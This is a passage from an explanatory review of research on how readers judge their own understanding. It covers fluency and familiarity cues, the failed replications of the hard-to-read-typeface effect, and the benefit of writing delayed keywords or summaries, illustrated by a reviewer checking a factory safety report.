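Telling people about this effect did not remove it. It disappeared only when the experimenters also asked them, for each solution, whether they recognized the word from the list. This gave them a reason to disregard how easy some anagrams felt, but not others.

A reviewer reading the third draft of a report will find it easier than the first, partly because she has read most of it before. She can't tell how clear it would seem if she were new to it. But she could mark the passages that have changed since the last draft, because the feeling of ease is more likely to come from repetition in the passages that haven't.

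Even distorted experience can be a better guide than general rules. Some of the participants saw each solution immediately before the anagram, so they couldn't experience how hard it was to solve. They had to rely on general rules, such as that uncommon words are harder to find, and their ratings were worse than those of people whose experience the earlier list had distorted. Telling a reviewer to disregard how a section felt could likewise make her judgement worse, unless she has something better to go on.

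### Familiarity with the subject

In *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987) proposed, based on three experiments, that readers judge how familiar they are with a text's subject instead of how much they have learned from the text. This would explain why the music and physics students judged their comprehension with some accuracy across a mixed set of texts but with almost none within a single field.

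The Chicago experiments fit the same explanation, since students there judged texts on unrelated subjects better than they judged excerpts from a single textbook. Neither result proves it, because similar texts might be harder to tell apart for other reasons, such as readers mixing up which statement came from which text.

Familiarity is an especially weak cue for a document on one topic. The reviewer already knew about factories before she opened the report, and her knowledge is roughly the same for every section. That knowledge may well help her understand the report and notice implausible claims. But if her confidence comes from knowing the industry, she would be about as confident after skimming a section as after reading it carefully. The same problem affects experts who judge texts in their own field.

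Glenberg and colleagues found that readers judged their comprehension more accurately after a pretest that let them see how well they could answer questions. Trying to answer a question gives readers a new cue that depends on what they took from that particular text.

### The first text, pictures and simplified science

Readers may also judge later texts by the first one. *The Accuracy of Metacomprehension Judgments* (Linderholm, Wang and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which people read a series of explanatory texts, either from easy to hard or from hard to easy. In the first experiment, people who began with the easy texts had lower relative accuracy. In the second, the researchers told participants to put more effort into the task, and the order no longer made a difference.

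The easy first text must have changed some of a reader's later estimates relative to others. If it had merely raised them all by ten points, their order and her gamma would have stayed the same, so the simplest form of anchoring doesn't fully explain this result. Readers may stay so close to their first estimate that random variation can easily reverse the small differences between their later ones. Or readers who begin with an easy text may put less effort into the later texts and notice less about them, which would also explain why the instructions helped. The two experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

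Reports often go from easy to hard, with a plain summary first and the methods and statistics later. A reviewer could start with the hardest section, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps with a single long document.

Pictures can also raise confidence. Serra and Dunlosky put their conclusion in the title of a 2010 paper, listed in Kent State University's bibliography *Text Comprehension*. They concluded that readers' judgements of their own understanding reflect a belief that diagrams improve learning from text. This belief is often correct, but it becomes a problem when a reader raises her estimate of her understanding because a diagram is there, without working out what it shows. Her confidence might rise just as much if the diagram contradicted the text.

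Readers can also misjudge how other features of a presentation affect their comprehension. *Learners misperceive the benefits of redundant text in multimedia learning* describes an earlier experiment in which redundant text impaired learners' understanding without their noticing. The researchers suggest that people mistake familiarity with a topic or a style of presentation for comprehension.

Simplified science writing seems to make lay readers more confident in their own judgement. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017), laypeople agreed more with claims, and were more confident in their own judgement of them, after reading articles written for the public than after reading articles written for experts. The researchers call this the easiness effect of science popularization.

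Greater confidence is sometimes justified, because a reader who understands a claim may be better able to assess it. But popular articles often leave out the qualifications, competing studies and details of method needed to assess a claim. A reader may be right that she understood everything in such an article and still be wrong to think she can tell whether its claim is true.

Withall and colleagues raised the possibility that simplistic introductory texts worsen calibration, but in their experiments they found no significant increase in overconfidence after people read one. This need not conflict with the findings of Scharrer and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Scharrer and colleagues compared popular articles with expert ones and asked people to judge scientific claims. Withall and colleagues compared people who had read about a subject with people who had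 not, and tested their knowledge of it. A short introduction could make people more willing to judge a scientific claim by themselves without making them more overconfident about their knowledge.

### A feeling of ease or a belief about it

Researchers disagree about how ease raises confidence. A reader may find a text easy and, without thinking about it, take that feeling as a sign of understanding. Or she may believe that people learn easy texts better, notice that this one is easy, and become more confident as a result. Koriat's account allows for both.

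Mueller, Tauber and Dunlosky (2013), in *Contributions of Beliefs and Processing Fluency to the Effect of Relatedness on Judgments of Learning*, tried to separate the effects of belief and ease of processing on people's predictions of how well they would remember word pairs. Some participants made their predictions before they saw each pair, knowing only whether its words would be related. They still predicted better memory for related pairs, and they can't have been relying on a feeling of ease, because they had not yet read the pair. In another experiment, the researchers measured how easily people processed each pair and found that this accounted for very little of the difference in predictions between related and unrelated pairs. The researchers concluded that beliefs were responsible.

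There is also evidence that confidence rests on feelings. Ball and colleagues (2014) varied the type's appearance and let people decide how long to study. Bold and large type influenced people's predictions of their memory without affecting the memory itself, and study times indicated that these biases were associated with items people had processed more easily. Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011), in *The Ease-of-Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias*, concluded that people's beliefs about memory and their judgements of it are largely independent.

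Kornell and colleagues support this with an experiment by Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004). One group predicted how many word pairs they would remember after ten minutes, and another group predicted how many they would remember after a week. The predictions were almost identical, although memory was much worse after a week. The participants surely believed that they would forget things over time, but they didn't use that belief in their predictions. The experiment shows that we can't assume a belief affects someone's judgement just because she holds it, though it doesn't test ease itself.

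The design of an experiment may influence which explanation the results support. When the same person sees both related and unrelated pairs, the contrast reminds her of what she believes about them. Koriat's 1997 paper reports that study conditions tend to affect predictions when each person experiences several conditions, but not when each group experiences only one. A prediction made before reading shows only that a belief can affect a judgement, because after reading the same person has other cues and might rely on those instead.

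For texts, two comparisons would help settle the dispute. In the first, researchers would vary readers' beliefs about difficulty by giving everyone the same text but telling half of them that most people find it easy and the other half that most people find it hard. In the second, each reader would see only one version of a text, either well connected or badly connected, with no label. If feelings matter, readers of the well-connected version should be more confident, and the difference should be largest for those who found it easiest to read. If beliefs matter, the labels should raise confidence mainly among people who think that easy texts are learned better, and might lower it among people who think that difficulty helps. The label could also change how carefully people read, so the researchers would also need to compare reading times and test scores.

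Explaining the mistake might be enough to correct a reviewer's overconfidence if it comes from a mistaken belief about easy texts, but may do little if she is relying on a feeling. The people who heard about the effect of the word list still misjudged the anagrams. Belief and feeling probably both contribute, but most of this evidence is about single words and word pairs, and readers of a long argument have many more cues to choose from.

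### When fluency helps and misleads the same readers

Ease can also come from the reader's own skill. *Metacognitive Monitoring in Reading Comprehension* (2026) measured how many real and invented words 104 Israeli fifth-graders could read correctly in 45 seconds. The children then read two 150-word texts and answered five questions on each, with the text still in front of them. They rated their understanding after reading each text and their confidence after answering each question. The researchers calculated how far these ratings were from the children's results, ignoring whether they were too high or too low.

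Among children who comprehended equally well, the more fluent readers made larger errors in rating their own comprehension. A one standard deviation difference in fluency was associated with errors 0.19 standard deviations larger for ratings of whole texts and 0.29 larger for ratings of individual answers. The researchers link this to overconfidence and suggest that fluent readers may mistake ease of reading for understanding.

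But the more fluent children also comprehended better, and children who comprehended better had much smaller errors. This indirect path reduced the error in ratings of whole texts by 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation of fluency. Together, the two paths increased the error by about 0.09, but neither this total nor the one for individual answers was statistically significant. Fluent children were slightly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in the researchers' model this is explained by their better comprehension.

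So fluency could raise overconfidence directly while also improving judgement by improving comprehension. The data are compatible with this but don't establish it. The main measure ignored direction, so a larger error could mean too little confidence as well as too much, and 42% of the children were underconfident. The researchers measured everything in a single session, and fluent children may be more confident for other reasons, such as years of praise for their reading. The children's speed on a list of words is also only a rough guide to how easy they found these two texts.

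Arithmetic may also explain part of the indirect path. The error is the difference between a child's rating and her score, so a child who answers every question correctly cannot be overconfident. Better comprehension would therefore tend to reduce overconfidence even if children became no better at judging what they had understood.

### Asking what the confidence is based on

In the account that *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* summarizes, judgements go wrong when people use cues that don't predict the outcome or overlook cues that do. Someone deciding how far to trust a reviewer can therefore ask her what her confidence is based on, and then ask whether that basis would have been different if the text had been wrong.

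Most of the cues in these experiments do badly on the second question. If the reviewer is confident because the report is clearly written, a mistaken report could have been just as clear. Her knowledge of the industry would have been the same if the report were wrong. She would probably also have remembered as much about a badly chosen sample of plants as about a well-chosen one. An explanation that an AI system has written to accompany a report can also be easy to follow when the report is wrong. But suppose she tried to find out how the 12 plants got into the sample. The answer would depend on whether the inspectors drew them at random or the plants volunteered, so her confidence would now depend on something about the report that could have turned out badly.

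Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 sections are sound and 20 contain a serious fault. If 90% of the sound sections and 85% of the faulty ones read smoothly, then 89 sections read smoothly, and 72 of those are sound. Learning that a section reads smoothly therefore raises the chance that it is sound only from 80% to 81%. Now suppose the reader instead traces each conclusion back to its evidence, and 95% of the sound sections and 20% of the faulty ones pass this check. Then 80 sections pass, and 76 of those, or 95%, are sound.

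A reviewer may not know what her confidence is based on. Koriat's 1998 chapter mentions research by Nisbett and his colleagues, who argued that people asked to explain their own behaviour often give whatever reasons seem plausible to them. A reviewer whose confidence comes from smooth prose could sincerely say she found the argument convincing. Asking what she compared and what she found is more informative than asking why she is confident. If she answers that page 12 describes the plants as volunteers and page 31 treats them as typical, she has reported something she could not have learned from a feeling of ease.

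A colleague's ratings can provide another check. Koriat notes that one person's predictions are moderately accurate for another person's memory, possibly because the same items are hard for everyone. If a colleague's ratings of the sections predicted the reviewer's test scores as well as her own ratings did, there would be little evidence that she had special knowledge of her own understanding. Her ratings could still help identify the hard sections, but the colleague's ratings could do the same.

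What counts as a good basis for confidence depends on what the reader is claiming. If she has answered a new question about the reasoning, she has a good basis for saying she understood it, but not for saying it is correct, because she could understand flawed reasoning perfectly and repeat its mistake.

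## Deciding whether to make the text harder to read

If ease of reading makes a reviewer too confident, whoever prepares the report could try making it harder to read. According to the disfluency hypothesis, text that is hard to read, such as small grey italics, makes people less sure of themselves, so they think more carefully. The idea is attractive because changing the typeface of the factory report takes only a few seconds and the reviewer needs no training.

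The hypothesis combines three effects that need separate tests. The typeface might lower the reviewer's confidence. It might make her more accurate, by helping her understand more of the report or find more of its faults. Or it might make her confidence track her accuracy better, so that she feels surest about the sections she understands best.

Any of these can happen without the others. If grey italics lowered by 10 points an overconfident reviewer's estimate for every section, her bias would shrink, but she would understand no more than before and would rank the sections in the same order.

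### The answer that comes to mind first

Most tests of the hypothesis on reasoning have used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short maths problems that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

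The arithmetic is easy once someone suspects that the answer of 10 cents needs checking. Researchers hoped a hard-to-read typeface would prompt that suspicion, because people would mistake difficulty in reading the problem for difficulty in solving it.

People who reject the tempting answer may also judge their own answers better. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) argue from seven studies that deliberative thinkers are aware of both the intuitive answer and the better one, so they have good reason to be confident. Someone who stops at 10 cents knows of only one answer and has no sign that anything is wrong. A reviewer who reads that safety is good across the company, and never thinks about which plants volunteered, is in much the same position. So a typeface that led more people to the better answer could plausibly improve both their accuracy and their judgement of it.

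### The first results

In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007) gave the test to 40 Princeton students. Half read it in clear black type and solved an average of 1.90 of the three problems. The other half read it in small, pale grey italics and solved 2.45. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03) and, at 0.71 standard deviations, large for such a small change.

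In another of their experiments, 41 students attempted six syllogisms, which are short logical arguments. On the two of moderate difficulty, students with the hard-to-read typeface got 64% right and the others got 42%. The researchers left out the other four, which they considered too easy or too hard to show an effect.

Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, later broke down the result of the first experiment by problem. In the second problem, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. (The tempting answer is 100 minutes, and the right one is five.) In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. (The tempting answer is day 24, and the right one is day 47.)

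| Problem | Solved it in clear type (of 20) | Solved it in hard-to-read type (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 16 | 15 |
| Widgets | 4 | 16 |
| Lily pads | 18 | 18 |

The typeface made no difference to the bat-and-ball problem, although people often cite the experiment as if it had. The whole effect came from the widgets problem, on which the students with clear type did unusually badly. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved that problem. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the p value would have been 0.36 if half of the clear-type group had solved it too. The original result therefore most likely arose because, by chance, the clear-type group included an unusual number of students who couldn't solve the widgets problem.

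Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011), in *Fortune favors the bold (and the italicized)*, extended the idea to learning. In their laboratory study, 28 people had 90 seconds to memorize 21 facts about three invented alien species, such as what each one eats. About 15 minutes later, they answered seven questions. Those who had studied the facts in a hard-to-read typeface got 86.5% right and the others got 72.8%, a difference of about one question per person.

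Their second study involved 222 students in six courses at an Ohio high school. Each teacher taught at least two classes of the same course, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would get worksheets and slides in typefaces such as Haettenschweiler and Comic Sans italic. The students took their normal tests a week and a half to nearly a month later. Those with the hard-to-read materials scored 0.45 standard deviations higher.

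*Perceptual Disfluency and Recognition Memory* recounts that these two studies won more support for hard-to-read type as an educational tool. But the classroom result depends heavily on one course. In regular physics, the gap between the classes was 1.55 standard deviations, while in the other five courses it ranged from 0.47 in favour of the hard-to-read materials to 0.04 against them. Without regular physics, the average gap drops from 0.46 to 0.24. The researchers also assigned whole classes to typefaces but analysed the results as if they had assigned each student separately. If one physics class was stronger than the other, the difference would have appeared in their analysis as an effect of the typeface.

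### Larger tests of reasoning

*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues, 2013) describes attempts in three laboratories to repeat the reasoning results. The hard-to-read typeface did not improve accuracy overall, although people of high cognitive ability seemed to benefit.

Meyer and colleagues then combined the original experiment with three of these attempts and 13 new ones, for a total of 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 out of three in clear type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved in hard-to-read type to 0.05 more, so any real benefit is probably tiny. Hard-to-read type significantly improved scores only in the original experiment.

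The result doesn't depend on the online participants, who could have enlarged the type at home. About 70% of all participants came from a single online sample, but the 1,489 people who took the test on paper scored an average of 1.73 in clear type and 1.75 in hard-to-read type.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many places, tested the syllogisms on 6,935 people. The typeface made a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, which was opposite to the predicted direction and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The result was the same among the 2,580 people who took the test in English in a laboratory, the comparison the original authors had recommended. Among smaller studies, Meyer and colleagues list one that found the effect on syllogisms and four that did not.

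Another of their experiments is closer to what a reviewer does. They asked 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The Ark was Noah's, so anyone who answers "two" has overlooked a false detail in the question. Song and Schwarz had earlier reported that people were more likely to notice the error in a hard-to-read typeface. In this experiment, 69% answered "two" in clear type and 66% in hard-to-read type, not a significant difference. Unlike Song and Schwarz, the researchers didn't warn people to look out for badly formed questions. A reviewer knows she is looking for faults, and this experiment doesn't rule out an effect on people who are already alert.

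Newer research also gives reason to doubt that slowing people down is the way to make them notice such details. In the usual account, people who answer "two" are insensitive to their error, and those who avoid it do so by deliberately correcting a first impression. Beucler (2025) concludes from three experiments in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* that this account needs revising. If some people catch the false detail straight away, a device that works only by prompting second thoughts is less useful.

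Meyer and colleagues found weak support for one of the original findings. When people bet on an American football game, they tend to back the favourite even after the bookmaker has set a margin the favourite must win by. In experiments with about 12,400 people, 61.5% backed the favourite when the question was in clear type and 60.0% when it was in hard-to-read type. The difference fell just short of statistical significance and was clear with only one of three wordings of the question. It may also have arisen because some people answered at random when the question was hard to read.

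### Whether people become less confident

As Thompson and colleagues point out, the researchers in the 2007 experiments measured confidence and accuracy in separate groups. The people whose confidence they measured either did a task that involved no reasoning or looked at the problems without trying to solve them. These people expected to do worse when the type was hard to read, but the experiments did not show that the same people became both less confident and more accurate.

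When Thompson and colleagues asked people who were actually solving the problems how confident they were, the typeface made no difference to their confidence in either their first, intuitive answers or their final ones. People felt surer of answers that came to mind quickly, whether or not the problem was hard to read.

People spent longer thinking about the hard-to-read problems in three of the four experiments that measured time, but they didn't change their answers more often. Thompson and colleagues suggest that most people may have used the extra time to justify the answer they already had. In Meyer and colleagues' pooled data, the test took 53 seconds in hard-to-read type and 50 in clear type, and some of the extra three seconds may have been spent on reading.

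Research on learning from texts has found a different result for confidence but the same result for accuracy. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes in a Text-Based Educational Context* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) pooled 25 articles with 3,135 participants. People who studied hard-to-read text predicted they would remember 0.43 standard deviations less and took 0.52 standard deviations longer to study it. They remembered no more (a difference of −0.01) and were no better at applying what they had read to new problems (0.03). In 2015, Meyer and colleagues thought hard-to-read type might still help memory because several research groups had found that it did, but this later, broader analysis counts against that.

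The two sets of results may be compatible. Someone predicting her memory has little evidence to use, so how hard the text was to read can easily influence her, whereas someone who has just solved a problem can judge her answer by how readily it came to mind. If so, grey italics might make the factory reviewer less confident in her understanding, which she has to predict, but leave her just as sure of her verdict that the report has no serious errors.

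### A typeface designed for memory

The best-known attempt to apply the hypothesis is Sans Forgetica, a typeface that RMIT University in Melbourne released in 2018 as a memory aid. Its letters slant backwards and have gaps, so readers have to work a little to recognize each one.

Taylor, Sanson and colleagues (2020), in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, tested the font Sans Forgetica in four experiments with 882 people. Participants found it harder to read than Arial, as its designers had intended. But they recalled fewer of the word pairs they studied in Sans Forgetica than in Arial, and the font did not help them remember or understand educational passages.

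In *Sans Forgetica Is Not Desirable for Learning*, Geller, Davis and Peterson (2020) compared the hard-to-read font Sans Forgetica with other ways of changing a text. People remembered words better when some letters were missing and they had to work out the word, but not when the words were in Sans Forgetica. In a passage about groundwater, highlighting some of the sentences in yellow improved memory for them, but setting them in Sans Forgetica did not.

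Missing letters and odd letter shapes both make reading harder, so difficulty alone can't be what helps. A reader has to think about which word would fit to fill in a missing letter, but she can get used to a strange typeface without thinking about the words any differently. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues similarly write that difficulty helps only when it engages processes that support learning.

The most relevant experiment for someone who wants faults found is in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading* (Cushing and Bodner, 2022). People caught more errors when they read a text aloud, but not when it was set in Sans Forgetica, a font designed to be hard to read.

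A *Harvard Business Review* article quoted in *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) recommends harder-to-read type for AI transcription tools, so that users will find and correct more errors. The article links to a 2009 review, but Collins says the review makes no such claim about typefaces. He traces the idea to the 2007 experiments, in which people solved problems and judged arguments but did not correct transcripts. By November 2025, the 2007 paper had 1,442 citations, compared with 349 and 139 for the two main papers that failed to replicate it.

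### Type size

Related experiments vary the size of the type instead of its legibility. In 2008, Rhodes and Castel gave people words to learn in either 18-point or 48-point Arial. According to Diemand-Yauman and colleagues' summary, people expected to remember the larger words better but remembered both sizes equally well. Later work by Ball and colleagues also found no difference in memory. In *Association and Dissociation Between Judgments of Learning and Memory*, Chang and Brainerd (2022) pooled the experiments on type size and found that large type helps memory a little, but much less than people predict.

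These results don't fit the disfluency hypothesis well. People were less confident about the smaller words, and if low confidence prompts more careful study, they should have remembered those words better. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reply that 18-point type is still larger than normal and may not have been hard enough to read. That is a fair point about legibility, but under the hypothesis, difficulty works by making people less confident, and the smaller type did that without improving their memory.

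A document's design, including its type size, can also make readers' confidence a less accurate guide to their understanding. Suppose the reviewer expects to answer 3.5 of 5 questions correctly on the section about inspections and 3 on the section about accidents, and that she does understand the inspections better. If larger type in the accidents section adds one question to her estimate, she will expect to answer 4 on accidents and rank the two sections in the wrong order. The same would happen if grey italics in the inspections section took one question off her estimate for it.

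A hard-to-read typeface throughout the report would avoid that problem, but it would be equally hard to read in the sections she had understood and those she hadn't, so there is no obvious reason why it should help her tell them apart. Researchers have studied this third outcome much less than the other two. Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from Maki, Foley and colleagues (1990), who found in *Increased Processing Enhances Calibration of Comprehension* that students judged their comprehension more accurately when texts had letters missing. There too, readers had to supply something themselves, so the result gives little support for grey italics.

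### The case for a narrower effect

In *Disfluency Prompts Analytic Thinking—But Not Always Greater Accuracy* (2013), Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied to Thompson and colleagues, arguing that many of the participants could not have solved the problems however long they thought. Oppenheimer and Alter (2014) likewise proposed that only people of high ability benefit from disfluency. This hypothesis is reasonable, since more thought helps only someone who can solve the problem, and it fits what Thompson and colleagues found.

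The claim that hard-to-read type helps people who are able to solve the problems hasn't held up in larger samples. Across four experiments with Yale undergraduates, Meyer and colleagues found average scores of 2.16 in clear type and 2.09 in hard-to-read type. Two experiments included a test of general intelligence, and hard-to-read type didn't help people at any level of it. The most direct test of the claim used hints. After people answered the three problems, the researchers told them that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Of 5,325 people, 2,145 then had all three right, so the problems were clearly within their ability. Before the hints, these people had averaged 2.46 in clear type and 2.45 in hard-to-read type.

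Only the people with the highest intelligence scores spent longer on the hard-to-read version. They seem to have been the participants most likely to benefit from extra thought, but they did no better. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether the effect depended on numeracy and found no benefit at any level.

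There is some evidence against the possibility that the effect depends on the task. *Many Labs 2* dropped any syllogism that fewer than 25% or more than 75% of a sample got right, so the remaining ones were neither too easy nor too hard for the people attempting them. The results of Meyer and colleagues' 17 experiments also vary about as much as they would by chance if the true effect were the same in all of them. If the typeface had helped in some settings and done nothing in others, the results would probably have varied more.

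Hard-to-read type may help only at the right level of difficulty. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues suggest that too little difficulty has no effect and too much makes the text illegible. But the failed replications did not use unusually mild typefaces. In the 2007 study, a separate group rated the hard-to-read type at 3.08 for difficulty on a five-point scale and the clear type at 1.54. In the large online experiment, the ratings were 3.7 and 1.8. Some more extreme treatments may help memory, and Meyer and colleagues cite a study of inverted words as one success, but inverting the text of a forty-page report would be impractical. Even if a narrow range of difficulty works, someone preparing a report would have to know it in advance for the particular reader and text.

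The title of the 2013 reply suggests one remaining defence of hard-to-read type, that it makes people think more even when they do not answer more accurately. The longer response times give this some support. But extra thinking is little use to someone commissioning a review unless it helps the reviewer find more faults.

### Preparing a document for review

The person preparing the factory report should use an ordinary, legible typeface. Hard-to-read type would probably slow the reviewer down and might make her say she is less confident in her understanding, but there is no good evidence that it would help her find more faults. It would also be a burden on anyone with poor eyesight.

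A reviewer's lower confidence could mislead whoever reads her review. If she says she is 70% sure of a section instead of 80%, a manager may think she read it more critically. But if the typeface caused the change, she would have accepted the same faulty passages either way.

The type should also be the same size and weight throughout the main text, so that the design doesn't make readers think they understand some sections better than others. Headings can be larger. The main conclusion shouldn't be in large bold type with the account of how the inspectors chose the plants in a small grey footnote, especially since the fault is in that account.

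A clear typeface and smooth prose may still make the reviewer overconfident, and the failed replications show only that a hard-to-read typeface is a poor remedy. The extra time she would spend reading it is better spent checking what the report claims. The person preparing the report could print the page number of the supporting evidence beside each conclusion, so that a conclusion on page 31 sends her back to page 12 to compare the two. The typeface experiments did not test this measure, but it at least directs her attention to where the fault is. To catch slips of wording, she could read the text aloud.

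An organization that still wants to try a harder typeface can test it by planting faults in a document and randomly assigning reviewers to read it in either the harder typeface or the usual one. It would record the faults they find, the sound passages they wrongly reject and how confident they are in each section. If reviewers normally find 60% of the faults, an 80% probability of detecting an improvement to 70% requires about 350 attempts per typeface, where an attempt is one reviewer checking for one fault. With ten faults in the document, that is at least 35 reviewers per typeface, and probably more, because some reviewers find more faults than others.

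The organization should also count how many people give up. Meyer and colleagues warn that hard-to-read type may drive away the least motivated participants when people can see the materials before deciding whether to take part. The remaining reviewers would then find more faults on average, even though the typeface had not improved anyone's checking.

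## Having the reader write a summary after a delay

Unlike a hard-to-read typeface, trying to write down a text's main points from memory gives a reader information about what she has understood, because she finds out how much she can still produce. In the usual procedure, she first reads all the texts, or all the sections of a long one. With only the titles in front of her, she then writes a summary or a few keywords for each, and finally rates how well she understood each one. Reading the other texts provides the delay between reading a text and writing about it.

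### Summaries and keywords

Thiede and Anderson (2003), in *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, tested summaries in two experiments with college students. Some students summarized each text immediately after reading it, others summarized the texts after reading all of them, and a control group wrote nothing. All of them then rated their understanding of each text and took a test on it. In both experiments, the students who wrote delayed summaries had much higher relative accuracy than the other two groups. Engelen and colleagues give the improvement as a rise in gamma from 0.28 to 0.60. They report a similar rise, from 0.21 to 0.64, for a later experiment by Anderson and Thiede (2008), in *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*

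Keywords take much less writing than a summary. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003), in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, had 66 students in Chicago read six encyclopedia texts of about 1,100 to 1,600 words each. One group wrote five keywords for each text after reading all six, a second wrote five immediately after each text, and a third wrote none. The researchers asked for keywords that captured the essence of a text, and gave "iceberg", "shipwreck" and "tragedy" as examples for a text on the Titanic. At the end, all three groups rated their understanding of each text from 1 to 7, then answered six questions on each, three about details and three requiring inferences.

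According to Engelen and colleagues, gamma was about 0.70 for students who wrote keywords after a delay and 0.27 for students who wrote none. The delayed group therefore put about 85% of the untied pairs of texts in the right order, compared with about 64% for the group without keywords. Students who wrote keywords immediately were also far less accurate than the delayed group.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 22 students. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.7 for the difference between 0.70 and 0.27. The texts were also on different topics, and readers find it harder to rank sections of a single document, so the factory reviewer might well gain less than the students did.

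### Whether readers reread the right texts

Better judgement helps only if readers act on it. After the first test, Thiede and colleagues told the students their total score but not their scores on individual texts. The students could then reread as many of the six texts as they liked before a second test, in which half the questions were new.

Students in all three groups tended to choose the texts they had rated lowest, but the delayed-keyword group did so more consistently. The gamma between rating and choice was −0.79 for that group, −0.35 for the immediate group and −0.36 for those who wrote nothing. Students chose between two and three texts on average, and the number didn't differ significantly between groups.

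| Keywords | First test, texts chosen for rereading | First test, other texts | Second test, texts chosen for rereading | Second test, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a delay | 27% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Immediately | 43% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| None | 44% | 55% | 57% | 60% |

The delayed-keyword group chose the texts they had done badly on and left out those they had done well on. The immediate group's choices were hardly better than random, since they had scored almost as badly on the texts they left out. On the new questions in the second test, the delayed group got 66% right, the immediate group 51% and the group without keywords 55%. The three groups had done about equally well on the first test, so writing keywords doesn't seem to have directly improved their understanding.

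Thiede and colleagues conclude that more accurate judgements led to better choices, and better choices to more learning. The first step is convincing, but the second is less so. All three groups reread the texts they had chosen, yet the delayed group went from the lowest scores on those texts to the highest. Better choices don't obviously explain why rereading helped that group so much more. Perhaps students who had struggled to find keywords for a text knew what to look for when they reread it. The groups were small, so chance may also have contributed.

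A larger experiment did not find the same benefit for learning. In *Effects of keyword tasks and biasing titles on metacognitive monitoring and recall*, 213 American undergraduates wrote up to six keywords for each of six texts, immediately after each text or after reading all of them. They rated how much they had learned, wrote down what they could recall, restudied any texts they chose and then repeated the recall task. The delayed group overestimated their learning by 1.79 points on a six-point scale, compared with 2.08 for the immediate group. But restudying improved both groups' recall by about the same amount.

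The researchers suggest that the laboratory setting encouraged everyone to restudy, including students who thought they had learned enough. The experiment is also a weak test of whether better judgement improves learning, because it didn't measure whether students could tell which texts they had learned best. The reduction in overestimation is hard to interpret too. Before restudying, students recalled an average of fewer than five of the 60 ideas in each text, and the researchers put anyone who recalled fewer than ten in the lowest of six categories. The measure therefore mostly shows that students who wrote delayed keywords gave themselves lower ratings.

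### Why the delay matters

Immediately after reading, a student still remembers much of the text, including some of its wording. She can probably produce five keywords even for a text she didn't follow, so writing them feels much the same for every text. Memory for the wording and individual statements fades faster than the situation model. After a delay, what she can write depends more on whether she built a situation model, so keywords come more easily for texts she understood than for texts she didn't.

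The factory reviewer could write "inspections, 12 plants, volunteers" immediately after reading page 12, even if she hadn't thought about why it matters that the plants volunteered. An hour later, she is more likely to remember that they volunteered if she connected this with the conclusion about the whole company. If she can only write "inspections, good results", she has a reason to reread the page.

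The keyword counts in the experiment with 213 students fit this account. Students who wrote immediately produced an average of 4.0 keywords per text, and those who wrote after a delay produced 2.5. Students who wrote more keywords also tended to overestimate their learning more, which would happen if they took a long list as a sign that they had learned a lot.

Anderson and Thiede compared two explanations for the benefit of delayed summaries. Readers might judge their understanding by how much they can recall or by the quality of their situation model. Students' ratings depended more on the gist of the texts after delayed summaries and more on details after immediate ones, which supports the second explanation. Engelen and colleagues cite another result that fits this explanation, in which keywords improved predictions of scores more for inference questions than for detail questions.

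Readers' own reports are consistent with this. Noushad, Van Gerven and de Bruin (2024), in *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention*, describe an earlier experiment in which students wrote delayed summaries and then reported what they had based their judgements on. Gamma was 0.71 for students who mentioned only cues to comprehension, such as whether they could explain the text, and −0.03 for those who mentioned only surface cues, such as its length. Students who mentioned both did worst, at −0.33, which is hard to explain and may be partly chance. The figures also don't prove that the cues caused the accuracy, because students who understood more may have had better cues. The researchers who ran that experiment concluded, in *Poor Metacomprehension Accuracy as a Result of Inappropriate Cue Use*, that weaker readers especially need help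 finding cues that predict comprehension.

Delayed writing may also help because it resembles the test. Both require the student to retrieve the text from long-term memory after an interval, and Thiede and colleagues give this as one reason to expect accurate judgements. This explanation is compatible with the one based on the situation model, but it suggests that delayed keywords will be less useful for predicting success at a different task, such as finding errors with the document open.

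The 2003 keyword experiment could not show that the delay between reading and writing improved accuracy, because the groups' timing also differed in other ways. The delayed group wrote all their lists in a row, shortly before giving their ratings, while the immediate group wrote theirs further apart and mostly long before the ratings. In *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues (2005) separated these intervals and found that only the delay between reading and writing affected accuracy. Some other delayed tasks did not improve it.

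### A delay without any writing

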